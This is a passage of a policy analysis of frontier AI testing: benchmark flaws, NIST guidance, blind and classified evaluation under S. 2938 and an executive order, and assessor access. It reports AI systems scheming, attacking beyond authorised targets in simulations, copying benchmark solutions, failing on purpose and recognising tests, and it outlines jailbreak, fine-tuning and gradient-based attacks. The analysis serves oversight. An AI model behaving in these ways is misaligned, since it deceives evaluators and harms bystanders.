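OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit found flaws in roughly 30% of the tasks, and OpenAI withdrew its support for this test too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.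 A government that had written either test into a regulation would have had to amend the regulation within months.

### Guidance and shared tests

The main American guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft released in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and applies only to automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software scores. A companion document on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, uses results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show that a statistical model of the scores can often express their uncertainty more precisely than current methods do.

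The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, built on the first of these documents in July. In *Best Practice* (2026), it tells third-party testers to score every model in the same way, but not always to use the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, it can be fairer to put the same amount of effort into finding a good prompt for each.

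Finding a good prompt creates a risk of its own. Testers who adjust a prompt until the score on 500 questions is as high as possible, and then report that score, will overstate the model's ability. The guidance suggests splitting the questions into three separate sets. For 500 questions, the split might be:

1. five questions for trying things out by hand;
2. 370 questions for comparing prompts and settings;
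3. 125 questions that nobody looks at until the method is final, and that alone produce the reported score.

The proportions are only a rule of thumb, and a small final set widens the margin of error. The guidance also recommends preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they receive the model. They should keep complete logs and record the exact model version, the settings and the hosting company, which may run a compressed copy that performs worse than the original.

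This is sensible advice, but the network leaves out red-teaming, tests of propensity, and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. S. 2938 mostly needs guidance on these topics. The Department of Energy could use the network's advice to measure chemistry knowledge, but would still have no agreed method for measuring how often an agent schemes. NIST's other recent draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), moves away from common tests altogether. It describes how an organisation can design an assessment around its own needs, which may be very useful to that organisation but makes its results hard to compare with anyone else's.

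National institutes also work together directly. NIST lists joint work between UK AISI and CAISSI, and the two have written a paper on analysing the logs of test runs. Joint testing is a good way to check whether a test is standardised. Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 600 questions, and one reports 67% while the other reports 60%. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, so the institutes would know to look for a difference in their prompts, settings or scoring.

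DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI and CAISSI released in October 2026, is a shared test of this kind. The government chose the subject, experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Older tests mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas a DualChem question might ask how to make a protein. Scale AI said when it announced the partnership that developers would be able to test a model once and share the results with institutes in several countries. That would save money, but an institute could rely on a result from elsewhere only if it knew the harness, the budget and the scoring rules.

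### Four kinds of blinding

The phrase "blind model evaluations" could refer to at least four arrangements, and each removes a different bias.

| Who is kept unaware | Of what | Bias it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The model | That it is being tested | Behaviour put on for the test |
| The developer | The test items | Training on the items, on purpose or by accident |
| The scorer | Whose model produced the answer | Leniency or harshness towards a company |
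| The assessor | The developer's own results | Looking for the expected answer and stopping there |

The model is the hardest to keep unaware that it is being tested, because small flaws in a simulation can reveal the test, as Astra's remarks about its tests suggest.

Keeping test questions from the developer is easier, and it matters because people post questions online, where developers collect them with other training data. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models learn tests that circulate widely, and that DualChem's data is therefore "held out". But if a model runs on its developer's computers, every question a tester sends goes to those computers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or study the questions, but the tester must trust the developer to comply unless the model runs on the tester's computers.

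Testers can check for leaks by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If a model scores 85% on the old ones and 70% on the new ones, it has probably seen some of the old ones. Testers also have to check that the new questions are no harder, for example by giving both sets to people or to a model older than the test.

Withholding items also makes a test's faults harder for outsiders to find, which S. 2938 overlooks when it says that blind evaluations will maintain "transparency". Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems. If nobody outside a government department had seen them, the flawed checks might have gone on rejecting correct answers for years. One remedy is to let a few independent experts inspect the items in use and to publish items once they are retired.

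Blinding the scorer matters whenever scoring takes judgement, such as deciding whether an agent meant to deceive its operator. Testers can remove company names from transcripts and mix different models' transcripts together before scoring. This works imperfectly, because an experienced scorer may recognise a model's style, and an AI scorer may favour answers that resemble its own. Testers could measure the effect of company names by giving the scorer the same transcripts under two different names. If the scorer flags 8% of them under one name and 5% under the other, the name alone accounts for the difference of three percentage points.

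A less obvious problem is that knowing the developer's results can bias the assessor. OpenAI reported at Astra's launch that the model never went beyond the authorised target in OpenAI's own test. An assessor who had read this might see an attack in an early run, suspect a fault in the scenario, and keep adjusting it until the attacks stopped. UK AISI simulated a similar situation and found attacks in 29.2% of runs.

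Testers have good reasons to look at the developer's figures eventually. The network's guidance tells them to compare early results with published scores, since a large gap may mean that the host is running a damaged copy of the model. METR's own measurement of Sol was so uncertain that METR relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores, and partly on the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. That judgement was reasonable, but it was based only partly on measurement by an outsider.

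Doing the steps in the right order solves most of this problem. The assessor can check the set-up on a few practice items for which the developer has supplied scores, run the real test, record the result, and only then open the developer's results for that test. If the two disagree, both sides can look for the cause, and everyone can see what the assessor found before it saw the developer's results.

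### The face recognition precedent

NIST, a US government agency, has tested other people's software since the late 1960s, when it began with automated fingerprint systems. It has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems. Its face recognition tests are the best-known example of a blind test, in which the developer never sees the test items.

A developer sends NIST a piece of software that follows a fixed interface. The software takes in photographs and returns a score for how alike two faces are. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that it does not give to developers. NIST already knows which pairs show the same person.

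Different developers' similarity scores may be on different scales, so NIST can't compare them directly. Instead, it sets each product's threshold so that all products wrongly match different people at the same rate, then compares how often each fails to match two photographs of the same person. Suppose two products each wrongly match one in 100,000 pairs of different people. If one misses 0.5% of true matches and the other misses 2%, the first is more accurate at that false match rate.

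NIST used a similar arrangement in one of its tests of AI-generated text. The test had separate data for development and testing, and participants packaged their software so that NIST could run it through a standard interface.

Advanced AI systems are harder to test in this way. There is a correct answer to whether two photographs show the same person, but two experts may disagree about whether an agent was scheming. Face recognition software only returns a number, whereas an agent may act for hours, so the tester has to convincingly simulate the computers, websites and people it deals with. The developer would also have to hand over the system, its most valuable property, and the government would need enough computing power to run it. The precedent therefore fits tests of knowledge, such as DualChem, much better than tests for loss of control.

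NIST extended the approach in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST (2026) describes AITE as a neutral host. Data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models for testing. Participation is voluntary. NIST protects the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that is not secret.

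NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the three opening tests:

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variations in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public-safety events in images | 3,000 | Cost of missed events and false alarms |

NIST posts results for every submitted system under the submitter's name, with the task, the measure and the uncertainty. A developer therefore can't submit five models and publicise only the best one. The scores come from formulas, so a scorer's opinion of the company can have little effect on them.

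Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes AITE as focused on model safety, but none of the initial tests measures an adverse incident as S. 2938 defines it. AITE launched with results from a single model, and NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. AITE is useful to a programme like the one in S. 2938 mainly because it already has a submission process, a protected place to run models, and rules for publishing results.

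Every score a developer receives reveals a little about the test, even if the test is well protected. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a 600-question test on which each should score 67%. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 3.6 points too high, even though the developer has seen none of the questions. The host can reduce this effect by limiting how often a developer may submit, or by keeping some questions for a final check.

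### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

S. 2938 calls for both standardised tests and red teams that match real attackers. These requirements are in tension because a standardised test gives every model the same tasks, while a good attacker studies each model and changes tactics when something fails.

Fixed tests lose their value as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. They found that many tasks in these biology tests no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. An average over all the tasks would therefore hide much of the change that matters most to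 a government.

Another weakness of fixed safety tests is that developers who learn which jailbreaks are in a test can block them without making the model much safer against new ones. A model that resists all 1,000 prompts on a known list may still fail on a prompt outside it.

Red teams can find that prompt, but their results are hard to compare. Suppose one team breaks model A's safeguards after ten hours, then breaks model B's after six. B may be weaker, or the team may have learned something from attacking A. A second team can help separate these explanations by attacking B first and then A. If it needs ten hours for B and six for A, both models average eight hours, and the apparent difference came from practice.

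Testers can standardise parts of an adaptive test. They can give each team the same number of hours, the same tools, the same access and the same definition of success, and let the team choose its methods. They might measure the time until the first success, or the number of different methods that work within 40 hours. But with two teams and two models, a difference in the teams' skill or luck can easily be larger than a difference between the models. Using more teams would reduce this problem, but few governments could afford to hire 20 teams of experts.

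### A fixed core with an adaptive part

The two kinds of test can support each other. A programme could test every model on a fixed core of withheld scenarios, with the same harness and scoring, and then let a red team attack each model freely. Officials could compare the models' incident rates on the core. The red team would look for incidents that the core misses, and the programme would add its best attacks to the next version of the core as fixed scenarios.

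NIST has already combined these elements in its ARIA programme, which uses model tests, red-teaming and trials with ordinary users on a common set of scenarios. Trained assessors review the results. NIST planned to give participants all the evaluation data, which is good for research but would ruin the scenarios for later blind tests.

Changing the core makes it harder to follow a trend. Suppose last year's model had incidents in 2% of runs on the old core, and this year's model has them in 3% of runs on the new one. The new model may be worse, or the new scenarios may be more provocative. If testers also run last year's model on the new core and get 3%, the scenarios explain the whole change. Developers would have to keep old models available for this check, which a law could require. The check also works better if testers replace only part of the core at a time, such as a quarter each year.

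The main objection is cost. At the prices ARC Prize reports, the 12 runs of Astra in the table above cost about $358,500, for one model on one test. Testing ten models this way would cost nearly $3.6 million, more than a third of CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million. A programme would not need every combination of settings, but it would need many tests, and skilled red teams are expensive too. Experts would also have to keep writing new scenarios to replace those that had leaked or become too easy.

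A smaller programme should probably protect the core first if its purpose is to tell Congress how incident rates are changing, and the red team first if its purpose is to stop a dangerous release. S. 2938 is closer to the first case, because its stated aim is to give Congress evidence for oversight, and a bad test result would not stop a developer from releasing a system.

However, the bill makes the core harder to keep secret, because each participant's report must identify the risks that the testers evaluated. A developer needs enough detail to fix a fault, but could use a full description of a failed scenario to pass that scenario next time. The programme could describe the fault in general terms and illustrate it with retired scenarios, or give full details and retire the scenario afterwards. If it retired ten scenarios for each of 15 models a year, a core of 400 would run out in less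 than three years.

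## Classified testing

S. 2938 calls for "standardized and classified" testing but does not specify which parts to classify. Classification is stricter than withholding test items, as Scale AI and NIST do. When a government classifies information, only people with a security clearance and a need for it may see it, and disclosing it can be a crime. A tester can keep a test out of training data with little more than a contract and a protected server.

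A programme could keep at least five things secret, for different reasons:

| What is secret | Main reason | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Developers could train on them, and attackers could copy the methods in them | When testers retire the item and software makers have fixed any flaw it uses |
| Threshold | A developer could hold a model's score just below it | When the programme replaces the threshold |
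| Results | They could show attackers which model is most useful or least protected | When the developer has fixed the weakness |
| Model's identity | It reveals a company's release plans | When the company announces the model |
| Procedure | Weak, since an attacker gains little from knowing who tests a model or for how long | From the start |

A programme can mix these as it likes. NIST's face recognition tests keep the photographs secret but publish each developer's error rates.

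The case for a secret threshold depends on what happens to a model that crosses it. Suppose a law banned the release of any model that could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. A developer whose model solved 62% would have a strong motive to make it fail a few more tasks. If testing is voluntary, a developer can avoid the threshold more easily by not taking the test. A secret threshold therefore protects a voluntary scheme less than a compulsory one.

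### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the main American scheme for classified AI testing, on 2 June 2026. Its testing section covers only cyber capabilities. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to create the scheme: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. It has four steps:

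1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials use a classified benchmark to measure the model's hacking ability, and compare the result with a threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

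The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If the partners get the model three weeks before the public does, the government could have had it for 51 days by the public release.

The period was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May, saying he did not want to impede America's lead over China. The signed version added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the three departments must consult, according to BGR. The Commerce Department, whose staff already tested models, must therefore be consulted on the scheme but does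 not run it.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model, leaving the definition to the classified threshold. S. 2938 instead uses a public compute threshold, which developers can check themselves. The order's threshold measures hacking ability directly, but developers have to ask the government whether a model meets it.

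The order is also unclear about who decides whether to designate a model. It directs the departments to "determine the threshold" for designation, then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Read literally, this wording has the director set the threshold but assigns nobody to apply it to a particular model. Most commentators assume the director does both, which is probably what the drafters meant.

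The order's promises of confidentiality and intellectual property protection also leave out the first test, because they apply to models that are already covered, and the government has to test a model before it knows whether it is covered. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models". If that means developers run the benchmark themselves, they will need either the test items or a protected system that hides them. The scheme's detailed framework may settle these points, but the White House has not published it.

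The order also states that nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Developers can decline to take part, or take part and still release a model after a worrying result, but several bills in Congress would make review mandatory.

The benchmark measures capability, so even if every developer took part, it would not give Congress the data on likelihood that S. 2938 is meant to collect. Two models equally able to break into a well-defended network would both be covered, even if one never does so unasked and the other attacks bystanders in 29% of runs.

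### Since the order

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the framework itself is unclassified but not public, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Stanciuc reported that an official would not say how the government would disclose results, which metrics it would use or when the scheme would take effect, because the government was still working out these details with the companies.

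At the end of August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). If he meant this literally, it goes beyond the order, which provides for 30 days' access only to models above the threshold. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There seems to be no public list of the models the NSA has designated, so outsiders cannot tell how many there are, if any.

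Other parts of the order have produced public documents, which suggests that the government can publish quickly when it wants others to act on a document. On 10 June CISA issued a binding directive on how civilian agencies should prioritise their cyber defences. Biometric Update calls it the clearest enforceable measure to follow the order.

### Earlier tests and the civilian centre

Government specialists were testing commercial models in secret before 2026. Nuclear-weapons experts from the Department of Energy worked with Anthropic to find out whether its Claude models could give dangerous help with building a nuclear weapon. Judging whether a model's answer is dangerous requires someone who knows how the weapons work. The verdict itself can be sensitive, because learning that a guess is wrong helps a person find the correct answer.

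The experts also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could use outside a classified setting. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had used this work to build a filter, which distinguished worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. This is a good model for classified testing because the developer got a usable safeguard and the government kept its weapons secrets.

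CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had a more public role. The department reorganised the centre in June 2025 and told it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The centre's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for publishing anything about the tests and did not include every leading developer.

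In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) had reported fourteen months earlier that xAI had already signed an agreement with the centre's predecessor. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements had meanwhile been renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI plan.

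White House officials told the centre to take down the May announcement, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose report appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the new order. The centre kept testing models internally. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

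The reports had not returned by November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, although members of Congress had begun asking about them in August. The centre had also lost two directors. The first left in April, within days of starting, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since been its acting director.

Its $10 million a year would pay for little testing even if it published everything. At $10 a run, it could test only three models enough to show that one kind of incident is rarer than 1 in 100,000, even if every run was free of incidents, and little would be left for salaries.

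In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

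Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Publishing the findings would guard against such interference, because anyone could compare a published score with the method behind it. If the findings stay inside the government, an official could soften them without outsiders noticing.

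The centre no longer publishes how particular models performed, but it still publishes other work. In October it released the DualChem chemistry test with Scale AI and issued guidance on incidents jointly with the NSA and CISA.

### Three arguments for secrecy

One argument for classifying tests is that publishing them helps attackers. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the order but explains the reasoning that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. This is convincing for the test items, because a task built around an unfixed flaw in widely used software is close to a set of instructions for an attack.

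The case for secrecy is less convincing for test results. UK AISI has published how often models attacked in its simulations and described how the simulations worked. The descriptions let outsiders learn of faults, such as the misconfigured router in the Zero Energy network, and give the results less weight. Secrecy also keeps information from defenders. Hickok observes that many security professionals at companies running critical infrastructure will not know what the benchmark shows, although the order is supposed to help protect them.

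A second argument for classification is that developers share more when they can do so in confidence. This is plausible for a voluntary scheme, since a company that expects bad publicity can decline to take part. But confidentiality doesn't require classification. NIST's AITE programme already protects submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information. Trade secrets are a good reason to protect what a developer hands over, but not a reason for the government to withhold its own threshold.

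Handing the tests to security agencies could also make developers more reluctant to take part. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might worry about national-security officials deeming their models risky and slowing their release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic is suing to overturn the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. The Congressional Research Service adds that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Other companies may reasonably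 doubt that the testing scheme is fully voluntary after seeing these actions.

Developers also have to trust the government's security. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could become targets for malicious actors. Classified networks should be harder to break into than ordinary ones, but anyone who succeeded would get several companies' secrets at once.

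This second argument would be much weaker under S. 2938. The bill requires developers to hand over material, so the Department of Energy would not need to offer secrecy to get it, though it would still have to protect what it received.

The last argument is that only people with clearances have the knowledge the tests require. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the government has "unique visibility into security threats" and access to classified systems that companies lack, according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*. This argument is almost certainly right for nuclear weapons but only partly right for hacking, because private researchers and UK AISI have built hard tests without relying on American secrets. Still, the agencies may know which flaws foreign spies are exploiting, and could use that knowledge to judge whether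 a model gives an attacker anything new.

This argument also helps answer a question that Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology non-profit, put to the Associated Press: what role does government testing play if the companies are setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside evaluators? The companies are about to do more of both. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that signatories to the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Private auditors can test most things, but not whether a model's answer matches a secret weapons design. Classified testing seems most useful for the few questions of that kind.

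### Errors, judges and silence

Outsiders cannot find and correct the errors in a classified test. Suppose a classified hacking benchmark rejected correct solutions to 16% of its tasks, about the share that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, and the threshold for designation was 60%. A model that could solve 70% of the tasks would score only about 59%, so the NSA would not designate it and the government would not get its 30 days. Cleared reviewers might find the fault, but there are few of them.

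The same fault is harder to correct if the agency that built the test also decides what its results mean. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, raises this objection in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside validation. If a model scores 59%, the director could stand by the threshold, lower it or question the score, and nobody outside the agency would know which. The NSA may also want to use a strong hacking model itself, which would give it an interest in how long others wait for that model and who gets it first.

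Secrecy also makes a pass look the same as silence. When a developer releases a model and the government says nothing, at least four explanations are possible:

- the developer never submitted the model;
- the model scored below the threshold;
- the model was above the threshold, and further testing raised no concern;
- further testing did raise a concern, and the developer released the model anyway.

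A hospital deciding whether to install an urgent software update, or an insurer pricing cyber insurance, would act differently in the second case than in the fourth, but neither can tell the two cases apart. In three of the four cases, a developer could truthfully advertise that the government had tested its model.

Congress could supervise the programme on the public's behalf, but the order gives it few ways to do so. Hickok notes that the order lacks unclassified summaries for Congress, a role for Congress's audit office, and a way to get the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. S. 2938 would do better on summaries for Congress because of its yearly plan. But if the bill's reports to developers were classified, only staff with clearances could read them, and those staff may not be the engineers who have to fix the model.

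### Cleared assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check the NSA's work without publishing it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements with a sponsoring agency. The Federation suggests four: MITRE's national-security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' communications and computing centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

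An assessor would act as an intermediary between the developer and the government, but the government would still make the final decision. The proposal compares this to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which an assessor examines a service and officials decide whether to authorise it.

The centres are well suited to much of this work. They have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Such dependence is one of the main doubts about private evaluators.

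The centres would be less independent of the government. They already work with the agencies that run the benchmark, which the Federation of American Scientists counts as an advantage, but this is also a weakness. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would choose the organisation that checks one of its own agencies. A centre that relies on the department for most of its income may hesitate to report that the agency's benchmark is badly flawed.

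The assessor could come from another department, so that it would not be assessing its main sponsor's work. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories, which are also federally funded centres with cleared staff, could check the NSA's benchmark. If S. 2938 became law, the laboratories would probably help run the tests, and a centre that works for the Defense Department could check those tests.

According to the proposal, adding another assessor takes time and money. Time matters more, because ten days of assessment would use up a third of a 30-day window. But an assessor could do much of the checking before a new model arrives, by examining the benchmark's tasks and running them on models that are already public. Only the new model's score would then need to be verified during the window.

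The government should also test the assessor by planting faulty tasks in the benchmark, much as testers plant incidents to check a scan. If the assessor finds 15 of 20 planted faults, or three quarters, and also finds 30 genuine ones, there were probably about 40 genuine faults, and about ten remain undetected. This estimate assumes that planted and genuine faults are equally hard to spot, so people who know the kinds of mistakes testers make should design the planted ones.

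Assessors with security clearances would help catch errors that might otherwise be missed and reduce the concentration of power in one agency. But their conclusions would also be classified unless somebody decided to release them, so the public still could not tell whether silence meant that a system had passed.

### What the government could publish

Much of the unpublished information contains no attack methods. The framework is the obvious document to publish first, since it is not classified. It presumably sets out how developers submit models, how the government protects them and how officials choose trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST, consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. Published criteria would also make it easier to see whether an administration was using access to reward or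 punish companies.

The government could describe the threshold in words and keep the tasks and the exact score secret. It might say that a model is covered if it can take over a defended company network without human help in at least half of its attempts. An attacker learns almost nothing from that description. A developer could use the description to judge whether to submit a model, and critics could argue that one attempt in ten would be a better limit.

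For each model, officials could publish a short record once it is on sale:

- the exact version and the dates of the test;
- the subjects of the test, such as hacking or nuclear weapons;
- whether the model was above the threshold;
- whether a second assessor reproduced the result;
- whether the developer changed the model or its safeguards afterwards.

A record like this would let readers distinguish between the four explanations for silence, especially if it also listed major models that nobody had submitted. Publication could wait until 60 days after the model's release if a safeguard needed repair first. Yearly totals would reveal less, but there are so few developers that the totals might still identify one. If the government reported one failure in a year when only three companies released models, journalists would probably work out which model it was.

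The order already allows some of this, since it lets the departments share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". But a verdict is easier to publish than the reasons for it, and it is hard to check without them. In December the White House said that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA. That may well be true, but before relying on it a reader would need to know at least who examined the discoveries and which systems they considered.

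The NSA has shown that it can publish useful material on risky AI behaviour. On 16 October, it joined NIST and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that CAISSI drew on its experience running secure tests of advanced models and their safeguards. The advice includes using computing infrastructure only once, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. It passes on lessons from the tests without revealing any test item.

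The document also defines a "control incident" more usefully than S. 2938 defines loss of control. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. "Significant" should exclude minor deviations, such as writing five bullet points instead of three. "Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused by inserting commands into the agent's input. The document defines near misses separately, so testers can count them apart from incidents. A classified programme could adopt these public definitions and report how many incidents of each kind occurred, and in how many runs, while keeping the scenarios secret.

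## Access for assessors and secure test sites

An assessor can test only what the developer makes available, which may range from the public product alone to the weights, the training data and records of how the company's own staff use the model. More access lets an assessor answer harder questions but creates more ways for a model or a trade secret to leak. A badly isolated test can also harm uninvolved people, as happened several times in 2026.

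### What each kind of access makes testable

Black-box access lets an assessor send prompts and read the answers. This shows how the product behaves, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit. But a customer's account comes with safeguards that hide what the model could do without them, and developers cap the number of queries. At 1,000 runs a day, an assessor would need about ten months to complete the 300,000 incident-free runs that show an incident rate is below 1 in 100,000.

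Assessors therefore ask developers to switch off the filters, which are separate programs that check prompts and answers. They also ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. Suppose 1,000 attack prompts produce 10 harmful answers from the released product and 200 with the filters off. A tester with access only to the released product could not tell that the filters stop 95% of the harmful answers, or that anyone who gets around them would get such answers 20 times as often.

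A model's written reasoning helps explain its results. A model that scores zero on a chemistry test may lack the knowledge, may be refusing to answer, or may be failing on purpose, and its reasoning sometimes shows which. But this evidence is imperfect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reasons a model gives for its decisions often don't match how it reached them.

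A language model chooses each token according to a set of probabilities. Assessors who can see those probabilities can read off the chance of a rare answer instead of sampling until it appears. If a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question once in 10,000 tries, assessors need tens of thousands of tries to measure that rate by sampling, but only one if they can see the probabilities. The advantage is much smaller for an agent, because its behaviour depends on thousands of tokens and on how the computers it interacts with respond.

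Fine-tuning means training a model a little more on new examples. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An assessor can fine-tune a model to measure what a thief could get from stolen weights, or what a customer could get if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Fine-tuning can also help expose deliberate underperformance.

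White-box access lets assessors see and change what happens inside a model as it runs. They can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to search for attacks systematically instead of by trial and error. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using open models, whose weights anyone can download, and then found that the attacks also worked on the closed models. Assessors can also alter the activations, the numbers a model calculates between input and output, to bring out failures that ordinary prompts might never trigger.

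Activations can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may adjust its answers to flatter a user's politics. By querying the model, testers can only collect cases where it doesn't do this. But if a second program can't predict from the model's activations whether the user is liberal or conservative, the model probably isn't using that information. A similar method might reveal that a model has recognised a test even when its output doesn't mention it.

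With access to training data, assessors can check whether the model has already seen the test questions, how much hazardous material got through the developer's filters, and whether somebody could have planted harmful examples. Records of internal use show what the company's staff and agents did with the model. Outside investigators could reconstruct the break-in at Hugging Face because they had the agents' transcripts. Assessors can also use internal records to count how often the model was used and calculate an incident rate.

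### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so their results depend heavily on which prompts they choose. They also learn little from queries about what causes a fault. The paper concludes that auditors should always disclose what access they had, and that audits meant to give strong assurance should include access to the model's internals and information about its development.

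*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that some audits may need more than queries, but emphasises that queries carry fewer risks and show how a system would behave in practice. The second advantage matters for a bill about likelihood. A model that misbehaves only when somebody alters its activations has a weakness. But users of a closed model cannot alter activations, so the result is poor evidence of the frequency of incidents. Large numbers of realistic queries, together with usage records, are probably more useful than weights for estimating how often incidents will happen. Access to internals is more useful for checking whether the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, and for judging what could happen if somebody stole the weights.

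Much of the evidence for white-box testing also comes from open models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reviewed public information in January for *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) and found that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box testing on a closed model. They propose three levels of access, matched to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires "appropriate" access but leaves the meaning of that word open to argument. The table compares their levels with the list of materials in the U.S. Senate bill.

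| Access | Level proposed by Charnock and colleagues | Listed in S. 2938? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with filters off | 1 | No |
| Helpful-only version | 1 | No |
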